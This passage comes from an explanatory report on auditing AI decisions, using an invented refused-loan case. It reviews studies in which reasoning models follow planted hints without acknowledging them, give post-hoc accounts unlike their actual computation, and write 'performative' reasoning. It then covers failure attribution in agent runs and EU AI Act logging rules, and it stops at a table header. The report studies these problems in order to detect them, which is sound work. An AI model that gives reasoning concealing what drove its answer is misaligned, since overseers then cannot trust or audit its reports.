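Written reasoning seems to avoid all these difficulties because it lists steps in order and in plain language, and the bank can save it with the answer. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought, another name for written reasoning, also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

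Written reasoning is worth taking seriously because a language model produces one token at a time and takes its earlier tokens as input, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But it also still has access to the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer, one from the prompt through the reasoning and one directly from the prompt. The reasoning is a true record only if the information that decided the answer took the first route. Concept bottleneck models are designed without the direct route that ordinary language models have.

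One test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the bank's model writes "income is 310 euros, which is too low" and refuses the loan. If it still refuses after someone changes the sentence to "income is 3,100 euros, which is enough", the original sentence probably did not cause the refusal.

### Hint experiments

More commonly, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions its influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, comparing similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the examples. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

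In 2025 Chen and others at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

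Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and calculated

fidelity rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

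The overall result was 7,161 of 10,276, or 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Results also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
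| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to position A, changed too few answers to compare.

These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. For Young's main figures, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for key phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the second method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% in the main figures, probably because a model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined its answer.

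*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (Redwood Research, 2026) tested 30 models, including newer commercial ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them. Anthropic had stopped relying on hint-based tests, saying that its recent models rarely used the hints. Redwood found that every model still followed some wrong hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most often, and they rarely acknowledged doing so. The open-weight models acknowledged hints most often.

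Models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of those models may have solved the question themselves on the second attempt, but a gap of 19 points remained after Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help.

Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1, and the choice of judge model may be part of the reason. The older Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement in the same texts than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to Anthropic's 39%. Nobody has established which judge is right, so a percentage for a model's fidelity means little unless the test and the judge are also known.

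Recent versions of the test remove some sources of doubt. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them, so an error after the hint is more likely to come from the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

A bank could run such a test itself without access to the activations. In an invented example, the bank adds the line "The branch manager recommends refusal" to 500 old applications. The model changes 60 approvals to refusals, and its reasoning mentions the manager in 24 of them. In the other 36 (60%), the stored reasoning leaves out the recommendation that probably caused the refusal.

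Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* describes a request for an alternative history in which US President Woodrow Wilson does not stay neutral. The model portrayed him as neutral anyway. In 27 of 30 runs, its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him, and in the other three it stated his neutrality as a fact without mentioning that this contradicted the request. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning behind opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question. Texts that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

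### Comparing the text with the activations

Hint experiments can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but not what the model computed instead. Attribution graphs can sometimes show that computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combined these results to answer 95.

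When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of these steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training texts. The model wrote this account after answering, so the account is an output explanation and doesn't show what happens when a model reasons before answering.

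In another of their examples, the researchers asked the model for a calculation that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't work out this cosine directly. They also told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning changed to reach those. But when the task required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever answer they suggested.

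A reader of only the two texts would have seen an ordinary calculation in both. In a pipeline, the 0.8 would look like a stage's result that led to the answer, although the model had derived it from the answer.

Boppana and colleagues used their probe to see when a model settles on its answer. On the easier MMLU questions, the probe could often read the final answer near the beginning of the reasoning, long before a second language model could find it in the text. They call the remaining text "performative". They measured this as the difference between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens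 by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

### When the task requires written reasoning

The GPQA result supports a more favourable view of written reasoning. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text in some form. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that the usual hints are so simple that a model doesn't need to write about them. It gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were themselves puzzles. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says the target answer is 4 more than the original length. The answer is therefore 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

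METR first measured how often each model could solve a clue without written reasoning. It then looked at 21,272 runs with clues that were too hard to solve that way. In only three of those runs, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the similar conclusion that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

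This is strong evidence, but it rests on a lenient standard. METR accepted reasoning that worked through the clue even if it gave a false source for it, as in one of its invented examples, where the model claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required the models to admit in the text that they had used a clue, they did not do so reliably, even on hard clues. The lenient standard is reasonable for METR's main purpose, which was to find out whether someone reading the text can notice unwanted behaviour. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others. The refused applicant needs more, because a stage record must also give the correct source of a number. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which could have made them mention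 the clues more often.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection to the hint experiments, arguing that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a text can omit the hint and still describe other steps truthfully. This is a fair defence of the steps the text includes, but an investigator who relies on the text to find a fault will be misled if it omits the step that went wrong.

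Many administrative decisions are easy for a large model. Comparing an income with a limit takes no more reasoning than the simple hints did, so METR's result is least reassuring in cases like the loan. Giving the scoring stage only a filled-in form, without the payslip, would help here too, because the decision could then depend only on the form's contents.

### Access to the full reasoning

Companies that rent a model often can't save its full reasoning. Redwood notes that the GPT and Gemini models it tested provide only a summary, as do the newer Claude models (Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5). Older Claude models show the reasoning itself, and so do open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers.

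The final answer is a poor substitute for the written reasoning. Young searched for words that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, but such a large gap suggests that a bank logging only the final answer will usually lose the model's acknowledgement of the hint.

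A summary adds another stage between the reasoning and the record, and it can introduce its own errors. Redwood judged the newer commercial models from their summaries, so when GPT-5.6 seemed not to acknowledge a hint, the reasoning may have mentioned it and the summary left it out. With only a summary, the bank also can't edit one step of the original reasoning and rerun the model from there. If the bank stores a summary, it should mark the record as a summary, so that an investigator who finds no mention of the branch manager knows that the full text might contain one.

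## Finding the stage at fault

Failure attribution means identifying which stage, step or component caused a wrong result. Records make this possible, but someone still has to work out which record matters. The most direct method is a counterfactual test, in which an investigator corrects one stage's result, replays everything after it, and checks whether the final result changes.

For the loan, an investigator can do this in a minute with a calculator by changing the document reader's 310 to 3,100 and leaving everything else alone. The scoring model then gives a default probability of 0.143, below the limit of 0.30, and the refusal becomes an approval, so the misread income caused the refusal.

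An investigator who applies the test carelessly will also blame stages that worked properly. Replacing the probability of 0.673 with 0.143, or raising the limit to 0.70, would remove the refusal, although neither original value was wrong. Correcting a stage must therefore mean replacing its result with the one it should have produced from the input it received. For an income of 310, the right probability is 0.673, so the scoring model needs no correction. The investigator needs a standard for judging each stage. The reader's result can be checked against the payslip, and the limit against the bank's lending policy. But there may be no agreed right answer when an agent chooses one search query over another.

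Researchers who study agents usually try to identify a single step that caused each failed run. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a common definition, in which a step is a decisive error if correcting it and re-running the rest would turn failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

### Two faults in one case

Now suppose that someone at the bank had also typed the limit as 0.10 instead of 0.30.

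| Correction | Default probability | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.10 | Refuse |
| Income only | 0.143 | 0.10 | Refuse |
| Limit only | 0.673 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Both | 0.143 | 0.30 | Accept |

An investigator who tests one correction at a time will find that neither changes the outcome, and may wrongly conclude that neither stage was at fault. Under the definition in *RECAST*, this run has no decisive error.

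Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, cover this case by defining their target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right result. Here, that set contains both the income and the limit. Finding such a set by replay can take a lot of work, because a run of 40 steps has 40 possible single corrections, 780 pairs and about 1.1 trillion combinations in all.

The Shapley value, which can divide a score among a model's inputs, can also divide the reversal of a decision among several corrections. Here the value of a set of corrections is 1 if it reverses the refusal and 0 if it doesn't. If the investigator corrects the income first, nothing happens until she corrects the limit, so the limit gets the whole credit. In the opposite order, the income gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives

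share of the income = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

share of the limit = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The bank can't tell from these shares how many repairs the case needed. Suppose instead that the reader had output 2,400 euros and the limit had been 0.20. The default probability would be 0.239 and the bank would refuse, but correcting either fault alone would reverse the decision. Each fault's Shapley value would again be one half. The table of replays is therefore more useful than the shares.

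Equal shares in one case are also weak evidence about other customers. A limit of 0.10 would wrongly refuse every applicant with no missed payments who earns between about 2,050 and 3,550 euros a month, while the payslip reader might drop a zero only once in a thousand payslips.

### Passing attribution back through several models

The bank can replay only the stages it can run. A credit agency's score, for example, may come from a secret model that the bank can't run. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) show how the bank could still find out which facts behind the score affected the bank's decision.

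The bank first divides its own result among its inputs, one of which is the agency's score. It then tells the agency how much the score contributed. The agency divides that amount among the facts it used:

amount for a fact = (amount for the score) × (the fact's contribution to the score) / (change in the score)

All the changes are measured relative to a comparison customer. In an invented example, the agency computes its score as 3 × (missed payments) + 1 × (recent credit requests), and the bank adds 0.3 × (score) to the log-odds of default. The comparison customer has no missed payments and one request, for a score of 1. The applicant has one missed payment and two requests, for a score of 5. Her score is 4 points higher, which adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her log-odds. Three of those points come from the missed payment and one from the extra request, so the missed payment accounts for 1.2 ×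 3/4 = 0.9 of the increase and the extra request for 0.3. The full method repeats this for many comparison customers and averages the results.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried it on real lending data, with simulated fraud and credit scores feeding a bank's model. Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that both scores were very important. Passing the attribution back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the applicant last fell behind on payments.

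The method assumes that the companies cooperate and use the same comparison customers. The amounts at each model must also add up to the change in that model's output. The result is generally exact only if every model is linear, and even then two facts that cancel out in the score get nothing. The paper recommends the method mainly for debugging and finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends exact calculations or models that people can interpret, though it says neither is feasible when several companies keep their models secret.

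This kind of attribution, like an explanation of a single model, would not reveal the misread payslip, because it takes every intermediate value as given.

### Experts' labels for failed agent runs

An agent's run may have dozens of steps, and nobody has specified the right result for each one. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on failed runs in which experts have already identified the fault. In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues published one such collection, TraceElephant, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

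TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. A program between each system and its language model saved every request and response, and any tool results it could observe. The traces also include metadata, such as the agents' instructions and the system's code.

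The decisive step in TraceElephant is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which may come after the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and another agent's job is to check facts, the run can still succeed until the checker misses the error, so the checker is at fault. By this rule, the refused loan could be the loan officer's fault if checking incomes was part of her job. Under the definition in *RECAST*, the document reader would be at fault for the same refusal.

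Three people with experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the runs, then settled uncertain cases by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component at fault and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even experts with the complete trace disagreed fairly often about the step, so a program's answer may sometimes be reasonable even when it differs from the official one.

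### How much full traces help

Chen, Wang and colleagues then gave the traces to a language model, GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps before it identified the source of the failure. In the main test, they also gave it the right answer to the task or the software test results.

| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
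| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. That is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. The full trace added 13 percentage points, or about 30 more correct answers in 220 runs, and the model still named the wrong step in more than two thirds of the runs.

Inputs help because an output alone doesn't show what an agent knew when it produced it.

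Replay added only about six runs, but it was a much weaker test than the one for the loan. The model named up to three suspect steps and guessed what each step should have produced. It then altered the request at that step to steer the agent away from the error, and checked only the next three steps, not whether the task eventually succeeded. The researchers had found that many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed.

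Without the right answer to the task, the model's step accuracy fell to 26.1% with the full trace and 27.6% with replay. A bank investigating a complaint often lacks the right answer too, because the dispute is about what the right decision was.

Early faults can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the model identified 8% of the decisive steps in the earliest third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A mistake in the initial plan may look reasonable until a search fails twenty steps later. The misread payslip is also an early fault, but the loan decision has only four records to check.

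### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and results on an older collection, Who&When, show how much newer models have improved. The collection contains 184 failed runs, some short (up to ten steps) and others much longer (up to 130). According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automatic method in the original 2025 study found the right component in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

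Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on this collection in October 2026 for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on short runs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on long runs (39.3%). Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the component, with 66.7% on short runs and 82.1% on long ones. But an engineer who learns only that the browsing agent was at fault may still have to read dozens of its steps.

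These improvements are large, but the test was small. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a sample of 28, so one run shifts a result by 3.6 points. Who&When also records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. Recent models might therefore do considerably better with full traces.

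Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, which read information from a model's activations, on seven small open-weight models. In every model, the probes identified the faulty step more often than the model's own answers did, on both short and long runs. For example, the best of three ways of asking Qwen 7B identified the step in 14.3% of short runs and 7.1% of long ones, while the probe identified it in 47.6% and 28.6%. On short runs, a probe on a small model came close to GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy.

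The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which may claim too much. The probes learned from runs with labelled faults, which the prompted models did not have, so the probes may have learned what faulty steps in this collection tend to look like rather than found knowledge the model already had. A second experiment gives the paper's interpretation more support. The researchers connected the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step with the parts that write the answer, and Qwen 7B's own answers on short runs improved to 30.2%. However, they also needed labelled runs to find those parts.

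### Separating the origin from its consequences

The step that looks worst often results from an earlier error. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and tried to recover in later steps. A method that judges each step separately may well identify one of those attempts as the error.

FALAT deals with this by examining how the steps depend on one another. A language model first describes how the task should proceed, without seeing the run's intermediate steps, so that the agents' mistaken assumptions are less likely to mislead it. It then picks out suspicious steps and classifies the links between them. A step may build on an earlier one, correct it, or produce something that no later step uses. In the loan case, the probability of 0.673 builds on the income of 310, so suspicion moves back to the document reader. Finally, the model reasons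 about whether correcting each remaining suspicious step would recover the right result, without replaying the run.

Rafi and colleagues report that FALAT, using the best-performing language model for each run length, reached a step accuracy of 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones. An earlier method, CHIEF, reached 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT may be less precise when several interacting errors cause a failure. Their definition covers the loan with two faults, but they tested FALAT on runs with one labelled step each.

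Labelling faulty steps takes experts a lot of time, while a bank can often tell automatically that a run failed. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) take advantage of this in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without labelled steps, apart from a small set for choosing its settings. An open-weight model reads each run, and SOAP gives every step a score based on how much its activations differ from common patterns in other failed runs. It then passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

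total = (the step's own score) + *γ* × (average score of the later steps that draw on it)

The average gives more weight to later steps with higher attention to the earlier one. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 2.0, the steps that depend on it average 3.0, and the final step scores 3.5. With *γ* = 0.6, the click's total is 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 3.8. The final step stays at 3.5 because nothing follows it, so SOAP chooses the click. On short runs, this adjustment raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

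The method in *RECAST*, by contrast, learned from 1,496 failed runs with labelled faults, as well as successful runs.

| Method | Labelled faults needed | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Probe on Qwen 7B | Yes | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| FALAT | No | 46.0% | 29.1% |
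| SOAP | Only to choose settings | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| RECAST | Yes | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The papers tested on different portions of Who&When, so small differences in this table mean little. Labels apparently did not help much. All the methods found the step at fault in roughly half of the short runs and about a third of the long ones. Missing inputs and debatable labels may explain some of the misses.

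Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, find faulty steps without labels or extra training. They compare the same model before and after it learned by trial and reward, and choose the step whose actions gained the least probability from that training, or lost the most. On the long runs, this rivalled AgenTracer, a method trained specifically to find faulty steps.

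Accuracy depends more on the test than on which of these methods is used. Who&When Pro contains more than 12,000 runs in which researchers planted an error, so they know where it is. After training on part of that collection, RECAST found the faulty step in 91.4% of the remaining text runs it was tested on. Random guessing was right in 25.7% of them, far more often than on the long Who&When runs, which suggests that these runs had fewer steps to choose from. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

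A better method can make up for missing inputs in some systems, which complicates the case for full traces. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on TraceElephant with the inputs removed, and it found the step at fault in up to 42.6% of Captain-Agent's runs. GPT-4o had found it in 30.6% with the full trace. On Magentic-One's runs, the two did about equally well. The experiment doesn't show how much SOAP would gain from having the inputs.

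### Testing a suspicion on an agent

Most of these methods identify a suspected stage by reading the record of a finished run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the record alone can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

They illustrate the problem with a collection of attacks on AI agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks they had classified used that channel, so the high share does not by itself show that agents handle such responses badly. A bank that counts faults by stage could wrongly blame a stage that handles more cases, since it will tend to have more faults.

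Pakhomov and Nijkamp want claims about causes to rest on replaying a run from a state saved partway through, with only the suspected item changed, or on a method validated by such replays. They cite ChainSWE, a study in which programming agents repaired several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work. The difference shows how much harm the earlier mistakes did, without anyone having to judge a transcript.

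Before changing anything, an investigator should check that an unchanged replay repeats the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried this with a simple program in place of a language model and with tools that failed at random. They restored five copies from each of 24 saved states. The copies from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the program's position in its random sequence, and adding it made every replay match.

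The final result was the same in all these runs, so an investigator who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed it either.

Correcting what an agent reads may not be enough if its error has already changed something else. Suppose an agent misreads 3,100 on the payslip as 310 and saves the wrong figure in the customer database. If an investigator corrects only the agent's conversation, the income will be 3,100 there and 310 in the database, a combination that might never occur in a real run. She has to correct the database too, or start the replay before the misreading.

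### Using the trace of a long run

For a run with dozens of steps, a trace and a good method usually narrow the search to a shortlist of steps. RECAST's first choice was right in 35.7% of Captain-Agent's runs, but the labelled step was among its top five in 78.0%. FALAT's choice was within five steps of the labelled one in up to 53.4% of the long Who&When runs. In a 130-step run, an engineer who read FALAT's choice and the five steps on either side of it, 11 in all, would therefore find the fault about half the time at best.

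That saves an engineer considerable work, because they can test five suspected steps by replay and lose little if none is at fault. But it is poor evidence for blaming a supplier or an employee. Even Claude Opus 4.8 named the wrong step in about 61% of the long runs, so a complaints officer who relied on its first answer would blame the wrong step more often than not.

Designers can shorten the search by having the agent fill in a form at intervals and having software compare the entries with the original documents. In a 40-step run with a check after every ten steps, the first failed check would narrow the search to the preceding ten steps, as long as the earlier checks would have caught the error if it had already occurred.

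## What laws and standards require

A bank that wants to find faults quickly has reason to keep stage records, but whether a law or standard requires them depends on the wording. Some rules require a record of events, and others require an explanation of the result or review by a person. A bank could follow rules of all these kinds without saving the 310 that its document reader produced, so it is worth checking whether each rule also requires a record of the stages.

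### The EU's AI Act

The broadest of these rules is the European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems, including the bank's scoring model, are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers assessing people's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under a safety law listed in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

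| Article | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Record of events |
| 13 | Instructions enable the deployer to interpret the output and, where relevant, the logs | Information about the system |
| 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Human review |
| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer keep the logs for at least six months | Record of events |
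| 86 | A person affected by a decision can get an explanation from the deployer | Explanation |

None of these articles mentions the stages of a decision. The duties on logs, instructions and oversight don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and its preamble cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

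### How far a log of inputs and outputs would do

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. For most systems, Article 12 does not list specific items that the log must contain.

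If the bank logs only the payslip scan, the refusal and the time, it has an automatic record of events and can watch its refusal rate, but the log does less for the other purposes. If the supplier replaced the document reader with a version that dropped more zeros, the log would show more refusals but no change of version. For monitoring after sale, Article 72 requires the provider to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. The provider of the scoring model could hardly do that without the incomes it received from the reader. The purposes therefore seem to require logging version numbers and the values that pass between models, although a provider could argue that regular tests on sample payslips achieve the same. The courts have not decided this, because Article 12 does not apply yet.

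Article 12 might not apply to the document reader. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A payslip reader sold as a separate product fits that description well. If it is part of a larger credit-scoring system, the duties for that system cover it too. So whether the stage that made the error needs a log depends on how the suppliers package their software.

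Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police watch list. Here the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so the last item on Article 12's list names the people who carried out this human stage. The list is the closest the Act comes to a stage record, but it includes neither the similarity score nor the threshold. For example, a system might give a passer-by's face a score of 0.81 and report a match because the threshold is 0.80. The police may have set the threshold too low, or a program that sharpens blurred photographs may have distorted the face. Either fault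 would leave the same four entries. An investigator could still tell which fault occurred by running the stored photograph through the old software again, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to keep that software.

### Oversight, retention and explanation in the Act

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A provider could hardly meet this requirement for the loan if the officer sees only a default probability and "income too low". But the article doesn't specify a method, so showing her the payslip would probably be enough, even though it would create no record.

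Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires of them. Six months would be short for a loan decision. An applicant who is refused in January and discovers in September that the bank misread her payslip could find the log already deleted if it was kept only for the minimum period.

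Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so the loan officer's signature would not defeat it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which the Court of Justice interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case, do require full automation. An honest account of the system's role should mention that software read the income from the payslip. It is less clear whether the explanation must also give the income figure, since "income too low" might pass as a main element.

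### Two standards for logs

Article 12 is so general that technical standards will largely determine what companies log. A company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the Act, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method is good enough.

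Two logging standards are in development. According to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the Act.

The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry much like a stage record. The entry can contain the time, the component or person that produced the entry, the type of event, the data and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for an entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. They include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, and signs of bias or model drift (a gradual change in how well a model fits its data). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering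 association, lists further details to log for errors, such as the failed operation, any retries and the steps taken to recover. The document reader reported no error when it dropped the zero, so it would have had no such details to record.

Which events a company has to detect and log depends on risk. The draft requires links between log entries only where they are necessary for managing the risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. If the bank's supplier has listed "misread income" among its risks, the reader's result is a relevant event and the 310 should go into the log. If the supplier didn't anticipate that risk, the log may contain only the request and the refusal, unless 310 counts as an unusual input. This is an awkward way to prepare for unexpected faults, since, according to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log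 until the system is running". Companies must at least explain and justify their choice of events in the technical documentation, so an auditor can challenge it.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. If the invoice pipeline described earlier skips its arithmetic check, the skip could therefore count as an event, whereas an ordinary log would just have a gap.

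The provider chooses a level of traceability based on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to discover the harm and find its cause. For a patient with a missed cancer, that would be much better than keeping them for six months. A wrongly refused loan may not count as irreversible, because the bank can still grant it.

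Under a note in the draft, which may change before publication, traceability in Article 12 means that the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a check on the product rather than on an individual decision, and the refused applicant isn't among those who carry it out. A document reader that drops a zero once in a thousand payslips may still be running exactly as its supplier sold it, so the logs could pass this test without revealing why she was refused.

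### When the standards will be ready

Neither standard was final in the summer of 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its final draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, listed both standards as under development. In early December the standards portal StandICT still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

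The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before Article 12 begins to apply to credit scoring. The Commission would have to complete its review in that time. The only standard to compare it with so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that it was approved in June 2026, and the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026). At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect around the beginning of October 2027, leaving companies two months to adapt.

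CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organizations, adopted an exceptional procedure that might speed up publication: AI standards may skip the formal vote if the comment round ends in approval. The organizations then defer the comments to the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, an objection to its definition of traceability might not change the first version companies have to follow.

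### Rules for particular sectors

Many organizations also have to follow rules for their own sector. The table applies the same question to some of the main ones.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly requires |
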